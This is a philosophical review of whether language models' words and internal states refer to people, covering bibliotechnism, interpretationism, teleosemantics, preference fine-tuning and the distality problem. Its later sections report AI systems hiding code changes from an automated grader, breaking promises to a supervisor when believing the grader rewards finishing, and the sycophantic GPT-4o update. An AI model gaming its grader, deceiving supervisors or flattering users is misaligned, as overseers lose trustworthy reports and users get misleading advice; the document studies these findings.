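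Wheeler supports his claims about training partly by asking ChatGPT how it works. This is weak evidence, because the model can only repeat what people have published. The larger problem is that designers' intentions are too general to settle what a particular phrase refers to. A bank keeps a record of which customer is which, but as Stone and Stojnić point out, when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to Amanda Guinzburg, no designer had decided that the phrase should stand for her essays. Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything.

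Wheeler also suggests that a model treats a name rather like a detailed description of its bearer. This view is open to Kripke's objection to descriptivism, that a name can refer to someone even when the description a speaker associates with it is false of them. ChatGPT's description of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, was largely false of him.

### Models as libraries

Lederman and Mahowald examine a view they call *bibliotechnism*. It develops a suggestion by the psychologist Alison Gopnik that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. On this view, the models transmit what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If that is correct, a model's words can refer only as the words in a photocopy do, by deriving their reference from the original.

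Unlike a photocopier, though, a language model composes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald address this difficulty by considering two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a large collection of text. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is an accident, and they judge that it means nothing as a whole. The second program takes a sentence someone wrote and replaces the name with another. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the sentence's structure.

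So a new sentence can get its meaning from two sources. Its words inherit their reference from earlier uses, and the way they are combined comes from a process sensitive to how people combine words. Lederman and Mahowald say this process must be sensitive to *intelligibility*, meaning roughly whether people can make sense of the result. Sensitivity to grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Models seem to meet the intelligibility requirement, because they produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish after training on gibberish.

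Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but quite different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on English. But a photocopier would also produce the same copy of a page in either language, and they accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original.

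### A stranger with an invented name

Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism can explain how models compose new sentences. They see a harder problem in *novel reference*, in which a model introduces a new name for something. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre, but probably no one had ever called him Marion Starlight.

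The problem also arises with living people. Suppose somebody leaves a flask of soup at the nurses' station every Sunday night, and nobody has seen who it is. A nurse tells a model about this and asks for help writing a thank-you notice. The model proposes calling the person "Wendrick" until someone finds out who it is, and adds that Wendrick probably knows when the night shift begins.

Copying explains how most of the words in this reply refer. "Soup" and "night shift" have long histories of use, and "the person" can borrow its reference from the nurse's description. But copying can't explain "Wendrick", because nobody had used that name for whoever brings the soup. If the training text mentions some other Wendrick, copying would wrongly make the name refer to that person. The chain of uses that connects "Wendrick" to this stranger begins with the model's output.

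A bibliotechnist could look for a human intention elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider several possible sources. The judges in preference fine-tuning might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could perform the task too. The designers might supply it, but that leads back to the two teams. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising source, but a reader can also find sense in letters that the wind has drawn in sand, even though those letters mean nothing.

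The remaining candidate is the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt. This reply doesn't carry over to the soup case. Robespierre is in the training text whoever writes the prompt, whereas the stranger enters the conversation only through the nurse. If a random process had produced the nurse's message, "Wendrick" would have referred to nobody. So the nurse supplies the connection to the stranger. But the nurse had not asked for a name, and had no intentions about "Wendrick" before reading it.

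On a different theory, *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. A good explanation must be simple compared with its rivals and must accurately predict what would happen in many situations, including ones that never occur. A falling apple doesn't count as wanting to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. But a desire for coffee explains why someone buys a cup far more simply than the biology of their cells does.

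Suppose the model intends "Wendrick" to stand for whoever leaves the soup. Then if a porter reports seeing a tall man with a flask, the model should describe Wendrick as tall. If two sisters turn out to have been taking turns, it should say that Wendrick was two people. If the visitor turns out to be Maria's brother, it should suggest that Wendrick was coming to see her. In principle, one could calculate the same replies from the model's billions of weights, but nobody could follow the calculation. An interpretationist concludes that the model really has this intention, and can then apply the usual theory of how people introduce names.

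Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, though many philosophers reject the view. Under interpretationism, beliefs and intentions don't require consciousness, and a model can have them even if it sometimes hallucinates. If a model constantly contradicted itself about Wendrick, however, the supposition that it has such beliefs and intentions would no longer explain anything.

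Stone and Stojnić explain how the new name refers without appealing to intentions. They imagine a human friend who plays the same game and gives the same description of "Marion Starlight", but who has muddled the history and means the politician Paul Barras. They judge that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. In their view, the circumstances in which somebody introduces a name and the conventions of conversation determine whom it refers to. "Wendrick" would refer to the stranger because the conversation was about the stranger when the name appeared. If they are right, a model's ability to refer to someone by a new name gives little reason to credit it with intentions.

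### What this implies for the word "human"

Every view on which words can inherit their reference allows a model to refer to people, because the model doesn't have to invent the word "human". These views differ more about the model itself.

| View | The word "human" in the output | The model's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning requires intentions, and models have none | Refers to nothing | Concerns tokens, if anything |
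| Training does the work of intentions (Koch) | Refers to people | Not settled |
| Sensitivity to grammar is enough (Green) | Refers to people | Not settled |
| Designers' intentions are enough (Wheeler) | Refers to people | No intention to refer to anyone |
| Bibliotechnism | Refers to people, derivatively | No belief or intention about anyone |
| Interpretationism, if models behave suitably | Refers to people | The model as a whole has beliefs about people |

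Bibliotechnism comes closest to implying that the word "human" refers to people while the model's own state refers to nothing. The word would get its reference from the people who wrote the text, as it does in a library book, and the model would have no thoughts of its own about people. Wheeler's comparison with a thermostat suggests the same view. Koch, Green, and Stone and Stojnić allow this combination but are not committed to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject it because they think the word refers to nothing either, and Cappelen and Dever reject it because they think the model also refers to people.

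Even a bibliotechnist can't conclude that a model's states refer to nothing just because the model has no intentions. They would also have to assume that a state can refer only as part of a belief or an intention, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state can represent something in a system that has no mind.

Interpretationism attributes beliefs to the whole model based on its behavior, and doesn't require any particular pattern inside the model to stand for people. A model might therefore count as having beliefs about Maria without having a concept of her, in the sense of a reusable internal state.

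If the name "Maria" refers to a person but the model's internal state doesn't, a chatbot's sentence "I hope Maria sleeps well tonight" would be about Maria, even though nothing in the program that produced it would be about her. The sentence would refer to her in the same way that a message printed on a get-well card can.

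## The view that preference fine-tuning ties the concept to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a language model's internal states refer to things in the world, however people interpret its output. A get-well card has no internal states, so its message can be about its recipient only because of the people who wrote and sent it. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer their argument as an answer to the vector grounding problem, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions. On their account, a state's referent depends on what the state carries information about and on why training kept it. Preference fine-tuning is their clearest example of training that keeps states for the reason reference requires. If they are right, a model's concept of a patient could be about patients even if the model never means anything by the word "patient".

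### What makes an internal state about something

The account belongs to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Philosophers developed these theories for animals. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue strikes. Teleosemantics holds that the firing represents a fly because it meets two conditions:

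- Information: the firing correlates with flies, because flies cause it.
- Selection: frogs have these cells today because the firing carried this information in earlier frogs and so helped them to eat.

Without the selection condition, almost everything would represent something, because every effect carries information about its cause. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent the age to the tree.

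Information alone would also leave no room for error. A pellet from an air gun sets off the same cells as a fly. If the firing represented whatever sets it off, it would represent "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallowed a pellet would have made no mistake. The selection condition explains why this is a mistake. Swallowing pellets never helped the frog's ancestors survive, so detecting pellets isn't the cells' function. Biological functions generally allow for failure. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping it, and a heart that stops still has that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the possibility of error as essential to representation.

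In the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set the same two conditions for a language model. The information condition is easier to meet. Nurses tend to write "groaning" when patients groan, so medical notes carry information about patients, and a model that learns from the notes can pick it up. The model is connected to the patients only through other people, but many human connections to the world are also like this. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can still think about it because others have told them about it.

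The selection condition is harder to meet because, in next-token prediction, a guess succeeds if it matches the text, whatever the text is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting tokens is the immediate function of a model's states. They need to show that some states also have a *world-involving function*, one whose success depends on the world outside language.

### How the world is supposed to enter the training

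Preference fine-tuning in its best-known form has four steps:

1. The developers give the model a prompt, such as "When did Marie Curie die?", and have it write several responses.
2. A judge compares two of the responses, say one with the year 1934 and one with 1944, and marks the better one.
3. The developers train a reward model on many such verdicts. It assigns each response a score r, and the training fits the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring response a to response b is 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).
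4. The developers adjust the language model so that its responses score highly without changing its earlier behaviour too much.

The fourth step looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. KL measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the responses that judges preferred.

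Marie Curie doesn't appear in either formula. She can affect the result only at the second step, if the judge knows or looks up when she died and therefore prefers 1934. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary dataset in which judges rank responses solely by truthfulness. States that help the model give true answers then persist because they carry information about the subject, which is what the selection condition requires. A state can have the function of tracking when people died and still contribute to a false answer, just as the frog's cells can respond to a pellet.

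Suppose a network's random weights happened to match those of a fully trained chatbot. The two systems would produce the same output, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the accidental copy's states would refer to nothing, because nothing selected them. Even brief further training could begin to give those states functions. This consequence is odd, but externalists will be used to similar ones, since Putnam's Twin Earth also implies that identical models can refer to different things.

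The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" like preference fine-tuning determined whether models refer to anything, when earlier training gives them most of their abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that reference is separate from ability, since simple animals have states that refer, and a system could produce impressive output without any such states. They also write in their later post that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

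This answers the complaint about ability, but another version of the objection is harder to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers style the most compelling explanation of what preference fine-tuning changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with "George W." and then what looks like a news item. It evidently already had information about Bush and lacked only the style of an assistant. If preference fine-tuning mostly changes style, the states that carry information about people existed before any judge rewarded accuracy.

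Selection can give a function to something that already exists by preserving it because it is useful. But a frog's useless organs use up energy from food, so they tend to shrink over the generations, whereas a useless state does a network little harm and can remain. A state's survival through fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it survived because of the information it carries. Better evidence would be that the judges' verdicts strengthened the state or made the model rely on it more.

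### Whether prediction alone could be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction can sometimes select for states about the world without any judges. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network that works out the situation behind a text can predict many different sentences with fewer weights than one that memorises them separately. Where this is more efficient, training should favour states that track the situation.

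Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. It received transcripts of games, without the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's. When they changed the record of a square from the opponent's disc to the current player's, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network was using this record to make its predictions.

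Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that games are unusual because their rules are fixed and explicit. They expect prediction alone to give states this kind of content only in limited domains. Given the rules, the moves in a transcript completely determine the position on the board, but Maria's chart doesn't determine how much pain she is in. One patient could be suffering far more than another with an identical chart, and next-token prediction would train a model to distinguish them only if some later entry did. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that a network can learn what a text implies, but it can't show whether a model trained on charts would represent patients or only the likely contents of their charts.

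Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples in a prompt could also supply a world-involving task, and they cite Patel and Pavlick's experiment with colour codes. But GPT-3 did about as well in that experiment when the researchers rotated the whole colour space, which gave the names other colours' codes but kept the relations among the colours the same. The right answers depended on which version the researchers had chosen, so any link between the words and the real colours came from the researchers.

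### Cameras and robot bodies

If this account is right, giving a model a camera doesn't solve the problem by itself. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to anything in the world, because its training rewarded only matching one kind of record with another. They say much the same of a robot called SayCan, in which a language model turns instructions into a series of simple actions. The developers didn't adjust the language model according to whether the actions worked, so its states gained no new functions from the robot's body.

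Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though either can help if the training makes use of it. In their later post, they point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train them on language, images and movements together. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot bring about the right result. If developers trained a hospital robot this way to help patients out of bed, it would probably acquire states that track patients' bodies. On the teleosemantic view, there would be a strong case that those states are about embodied people, even if nobody had judged any of the model's sentences.

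### What the reward depends on when the subject is a person

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on factual accuracy, but they say that all three of the usual aims of preference fine-tuning (helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty) arguably involve the world. Whether these aims involve a particular person is a separate question. One way to test this is to ask whether raters would have preferred a different response if the person's situation had been different.

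| What the judge goes by | Would the reward change if the person's situation changed? |
|---|---|
| Whether a claim about a named person is accurate | Yes, if the judge checks |
| Whether the judge likes the response | Only if the change affects what the judge likes |
| Whether the response looks harmless to someone in a written description | No, because the person may not exist |

The link between the concept and the world is strongest when judges check answers for accuracy about a named person. Suppose one answer says Maria went home on Tuesday and another says Wednesday. A judge looks up the day, finds that it was Tuesday, and prefers the first answer. If Maria had gone home on Wednesday, the judge would have preferred the second.

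Satisfaction is less straightforward because it depends on a living person, the judge. If Maria herself uses the chatbot and clicks thumbs-up, her reaction affects the training. But she rates the answer when she reads it, so the thumbs-up stays in the data even if she follows the advice and gets worse a week later.

Judges can often decide whether a response is harmful without considering any particular real person. For example, a judge might read an invented message from a seventy-year-old man with a weak heart who wants to double his medication, and reject a response that tells him to go ahead. The man doesn't exist and can't be harmed, but the verdict still depends on what large doses do to human bodies, which people know from what has happened to actual patients. Preference fine-tuning on such verdicts could therefore support a general concept of human beings without linking it to any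 individual. It also doesn't reward the model for distinguishing real people from characters, since a good answer to an invented patient earns the same reward as a good answer to a real one.

The account can apply to Maria even though very few judges will ever check a claim about her. A frog's cells can represent the fly in front of it, though none of the frog's ancestors met that fly, because the cells have the general function of indicating whatever fly is present. Similarly, training could give a state the general function of tracking the condition of whichever person a text describes. When a nurse types in Maria's notes, the state would then be about Maria. This is only true if training selected the state for tracking people's conditions, which depends on what the judges rewarded.

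### A hundred claims about people

A small calculation shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose a model learns from 100 claims about people, divided as follows.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 10 |
| False | 15 | 5 |

Suppose also that training could strengthen either of two internal states, one active when a claim is true and the other when it is plausible. The judge accepts or rejects each claim, and training strengthens the state that matches the judge's verdicts more often.

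A judge who goes by plausibility accepts 85 of the 100 claims and rejects 15. The plausibility-tracking state matches this judge's verdict on all 100. The truth-tracking state matches it on 75, made up of the 70 claims that are true and plausible and the 5 that are false and implausible. If the judge checks the facts instead, the truth-tracking state matches on all 100 and the plausibility-tracking state on 75, so the same claims can select for either state, depending on the judge.

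Real judges probably check some claims and guess at others. If a judge checks a randomly chosen share q of the claims and goes by plausibility on the rest, the expected numbers of agreements are:

- Truth-tracking state: 100q + 75(1 − q) = 75 + 25q
- Plausibility-tracking state: 75q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 25q

The two are equal when q is one half, so in this example a judge has to check more than half of the claims before training favours the truth. A model's accuracy is also poor evidence of what its states track, because a model that asserted every plausible claim in the example would be right 70 times out of 85, or about 82 per cent, without tracking the truth.

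A third possible state tracks whatever the judge will accept. It agrees with either judge 100 times out of 100. If the judge always checks the facts, this state and the truth-tracking state respond identically to every claim, so the rewards don't favor either one.

The calculation is a great simplification, because training adjusts billions of weights together rather than choosing between ready-made states. But it shows that the fine-tuning argument needs evidence that judges check facts about people often enough, and that models learn to track those facts rather than the judges' opinions.

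### What judges reward in practice

The evidence on human judges is not very encouraging. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that people choosing between a cautious, accurate answer and a confident, slightly wrong one often pick the confident one. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed human preferences collected by Anthropic in a 2024 study and found that judges were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

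*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after preference fine-tuning. The share of its responses that received the highest possible rating rose clearly, to more than 80 per cent. But in a marketplace scenario, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled people with statements that were technically true. This is roughly what one would expect from judges who rate answers by how they sound.

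It is less clear why this happens. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. Models might become more agreeable because of what the reward model has learned, how the software optimises for it, or both.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

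OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure things like whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its standard tests had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

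This episode supports part of the fine-tuning argument, since OpenAI includes correctness among its rewards and believes its main reward signal had restrained the flattery. It also shows how easily that restraint can weaken. Living people gave the thumbs-up, but someone who enjoys having their anger confirmed may be worse off for it. If training selects a state because it predicts thumbs-up clicks, that state is about people only in the sense that it tracks what they approve of.

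AI judges raise a further problem because they normally receive only text. In a test of political fairness described by Anthropic (2026), one Claude model grades another's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests. AI judges used in training grade answers in a similar way. If such a judge can't look anything up, its verdict on a claim about Maria can depend on Maria only through what it has already learned from text. Its own concepts would have to refer to people before its verdicts could help another model's concepts do so. A judge with access to the hospital's database could check the claim, and its verdict would then depend on Maria through her record.

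### Models that track the grader

A state that tracks the judge could arise in practice, not only in the calculation. Anthropic says that, during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. A model that does this is evidently responding to the grader's procedures as well as to the task.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what they intend.

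To separate the two, they changed what copies of a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers, according to which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how an AI system behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

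Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one long training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. In one published transcript, it recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader only tests the code, and decides to make the promise and break it.

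The same pattern appeared with trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership across 14 sets of tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted only the preferences of users and leadership.

The study covers only one training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and it mostly uses short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that training on invented documents may have changed the model in ways they didn't intend. Preference fine-tuning of a finished chatbot, with judges who care about honesty, could have different effects.

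The results support the fine-tuning argument's general claim, because they suggest that training can select for states about something outside the text. A grader is a real process, and the late model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about that process. But the argument was meant to show how a concept could come to be about Maria, and here training seems to have strengthened the model's sensitivity to its grader. The model may still have had a concept of people, since it needs some representation of what it has promised and to whom in order to break a promise to a supervisor and keep quiet about it. The study measures which considerations guide the model's behaviour, and a concept of the supervisor could exist without guiding it.

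### Whether a borrowed link to the world counts

Cojocariu objects to the fine-tuning argument even if judges check every fact. He accepts that training involves real selection, but questions what it selects for. A frog that misidentifies flies goes hungry, so the animal that represents the flies also benefits or suffers from how well it does so. Nothing happens to a language model if Maria is in pain. The human judge is in contact with the world, while the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely in future. Cojocariu concludes that the model *borrows* its connection to the world from the judges and has none of its own.

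He adds that the frog's cells respond to the fly only while it is there, whereas a model's states respond to text. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars, where going outside without a suit is fatal. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

The Mars example is less damaging to this view than it looks. A pharmacist who relies on last week's prescription may also be out of date about Maria but is still thinking about her. The model's advice is dangerous to the settlers because it is about going outside. If "outside" referred only to a pattern in old text, the advice wouldn't be a mistake about Mars.

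The point about who benefits isn't decisive either, because a system can apparently acquire a function from somebody else's purposes. Police handlers train dogs to find explosives by rewarding them with a toy. The dogs have no use for explosives, and the handlers' concern for the public determines what counts as success, but the dogs' response still seems to be about explosives. Cojocariu could answer that the dogs at least smell the explosives for themselves, whereas a text-trained model receives only descriptions.

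Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also borrow their connection to things from others. Someone who has only heard about enriched uranium depends entirely on other people for the connection to it, but their thoughts are about uranium whether or not anybody interprets them. Solving the grounding problem requires that a model's states refer without the help of an outside interpreter, but the model need not have established the connection alone.

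This reply works well for uranium, but people who borrow a concept still differ from a text-only model. Someone who learns about uranium from a book has handled metal and been ill, and the pharmacist who has never met Maria has met other people and been in pain, while a text-only model borrows everything from human beings. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it prevents reference.

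Cojocariu in effect wants teleosemantics to require that selection take place in contact with the thing represented. His reason is that the theory became credible through animals such as frogs and bees, which all meet this condition. That is a good reason to be cautious about extending the theory to language models, but it doesn't show that the extension is wrong, because the early examples could all share this feature without the theory depending on it.

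Suppose a judge calls the hospital ward to ask how Maria is before choosing between two answers about her. The model receives only a number, not a record of the call. But if Maria had been in more pain that morning, the nurse would have said so, the judge would have chosen the other answer, and training would have adjusted the weights differently.

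## Which link in the chain the concept picks out

When the judge calls the ward, a chain of causes runs from Maria's pain to the model's weights. Even if the resulting concept refers to something, we still have to explain why it refers to Maria, at the start of the chain, and not to the text in between.

Researchers disagree about which link a concept picks out. Bender and Koller think it is only the text, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can connect a model's concepts to things beyond the text. Mandelkern and Linzen trace words back to people, but not concepts. Rhee describes the whole chain: the world shapes what people do, which shapes their language, then the training data, the weights, and finally the model's activity when it reads a particular input. Philosophers call the near links in such a chain *proximal*, such as the text a model is trained on, and the far ones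 *distal*, such as the people behind that text.

### Why the nearest link correlates best

The same problem arises for eyesight, where philosophers call it the *distality problem*. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson asks why a thought caused by cows should mean "there's a cow" and not "there's a cow-shaped retinal impression", since the impression also causes the thought.

One might answer that a state refers to whatever it carries most information about. For a language model, this always gives the text. Let W be whether Maria is in pain, T what her chart says about it, and R the model's internal state. If Maria affects the state only through the chart, a theorem called the *data-processing inequality* applies:

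I(W; R) ≤ I(T; R)

I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives one bit. The inequality means that the state cannot carry more information about Maria than about her chart.

Suppose the odds that Maria is in pain are even, the chart is right 90 per cent of the time either way, and the state simply copies the chart. The state then carries 1 bit about the chart. About Maria it carries

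1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

Suppose three nurses each write a note about Maria, each note is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A state that matches the majority of the notes is right about Maria 97.2 per cent of the time, but it matches any particular note only 91 per cent of the time.

| What the state carries information about | It copies one note | It follows the majority of three notes |
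|---|---|---|
| Whether Maria is in pain | 0.53 bits | 0.82 bits |
| Any one of the notes it uses | 1 bit | 0.56 bits |
| All the notes it uses, taken together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The state in the last column carries more information about Maria than about any single note. It still carries most about the three notes together, as the theorem requires. (Real nurses read one another's notes and repeat one another's mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.)

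But the theorem also applies to eyesight. Visual information about Maria reaches the nurse's brain through the retinas, so the brain can't carry more information about Maria than about the retinas. If the best-correlated item were always the referent, nobody's perception would ever refer to a patient. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, by Artiga and Sebastián, raises a similar problem for several recent theories that rely on information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) adds that people see a chair across the room as a solid object at a distance, and that they would not try to walk over and sit on it if they saw it as a pattern of firing in the retina.

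So the fact that a model's concepts correlate best with text does not show that they are about text.

### How theories of perception get past the retina

The philosopher Karen Neander used the difference between a means and an end to decide which link in a causal chain a representation picks out. When a worm passes a toad, it reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the toad's retina, and the pattern makes certain cells in the midbrain fire. Evolution selected the toad's visual system for responding to both the pattern and the worm, but the toad responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the worm, not the other way round. On Neander's rule, the cells represent the end, which is the worm, or at least its shape and movement.

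Peter Schulte objects that this rule can pick out a cause too far back in the chain. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that snap at red insects because they need potassium. The rule seems to imply that the toads' cells represent potassium, although Neander thought vision represents only surface features such as colour.

Schulte's own solution starts from *constancy mechanisms*, which produce the same state from very different sensory inputs. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* quotes Schulte's example of a toad seeing an object one centimetre high. The object's image covers 2 degrees of the toad's field of view at a distance and 32 degrees close up, but the toad's cells fire in both cases. The object is present each time, although the retinal pattern differs.

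One could still say that the cells represent "this pattern, or that one, or that one". Schulte rules this out by preferring the most natural cause, meaning the one that takes the fewest "or"s to describe. If several natural causes remain, he prefers the most immediate, which favours the insect's red colour over its potassium.

Garson finds the preference for natural causes ad hoc and returns to a proposal that Fred Dretske made in 1986. A kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or sound, and it can learn new signs, such as a smell. Because the rat can keep adding signs, its internal state can't represent any fixed list of them, so the remaining candidate for what the state represents is the snake.

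Balthazar points out that a capacity for constancy matters only if animals used it while evolution was selecting it. If every ancestor met its prey under identical conditions, the prey always produced the same retinal pattern, so the animal's history gives no reason to think its concept picks out the prey rather than the pattern.

On Nicholas Shea's theory, what something represents depends on what explains success. As Williams describes it, a rat's brain contains *place cells*, each of which fires mostly in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together. In some models, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find a short route to a goal, such as food. The rat reaches the food only if the pattern matches the layout of the places, so on Shea's theory the cells represent places. A match with something else, such as distances between asteroids in another galaxy, would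 not explain the rat's success.

### Applying these theories to text

Neander and Schulte meant their accounts for perception, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such accounts are hard to extend to concepts. For example, people think about tomorrow, but tomorrow doesn't cause those thoughts. Applying these accounts to a model's concept of a patient therefore tests the accounts as much as it tests the model.

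A language model seems to have something like constancy. A good model can draw similar conclusions from "Maria groaned all night", "8 out of 10 on the pain scale" and "asked twice for morphine", though they share almost no words. Training text is varied enough to meet Balthazar's condition, at least for pain in general. Describing the cause as text would mean listing an enormous number of alternative sentences, so Schulte's preference for natural causes appears to favour pain over text.

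But text offers a candidate with no clear counterpart on the retina. All these sentences *report that someone is in pain*, and that description contains no "or". Reports of pain are also more reliably present in training than pain is, because novels and exam questions describe pain that nobody felt. Schulte looks for a cause that is always present in normal cases, and prefers the more immediate one if there is a tie. Both criteria seem to favour the report.

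The sentences form a group only because of what they mean, so nobody can describe the group without mentioning people and pain. A defender of reference to people can point this out, but it doesn't show that the model's concept refers to people. In the same way, a catalogue of ghost stories lists only stories, even though nobody can compile it without the idea of a ghost.

The result of applying Neander's rule depends on the training. A model trained on next-token prediction might respond to earlier notes as a means of responding to Maria's condition, but it would respond to her condition only as a means of predicting the next note. That doesn't by itself make the concept about notes, just as a toad's cells don't represent a full stomach even though the toad responds to the worm as a means of eating. But for the concept to refer to Maria's condition, training would have to favour responding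 to her condition over responding to the notes, and prediction rewards this only where it helps with later text.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's states might represent the world and the people who wrote its training text. But it argues that these states aren't flawed just because they are false, since the only standard for them is how well they help to model the data. It concludes from this that models don't have beliefs, but leaves open whether their states represent anything.

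When judges check the facts and reward accuracy, Maria's condition is more plausibly the end, and the wording of her notes the means. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes even this, arguing that the states of a model trained only on prediction represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human *beliefs*, as expressed in text and in judges' verdicts. On this view, there is another link between the model and Maria. The distality problem then arises again, because a judge's belief may itself be a means of tracking the facts.

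Williams, applying Shea's theory, suggests how researchers could investigate this. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name capitals, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. In his view, a model gets the task of naming capitals only through fine-tuning. A model with only the predictive task could still represent the real capitals as an intermediate step. It might use the right answer to predict what somebody bad at geography would write.

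His proposed test is to alter the arrangement of a model's internal states, once to bring it closer to the facts and once to bring it closer to the statistics of text. The facts and the statistics can differ, since people may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. If the change towards the facts improves the model's performance more than the other change does, the model relies on a match with the facts. Better performance means more probable text for a model trained only to predict, and more accurate answers for one fine-tuned for accuracy.

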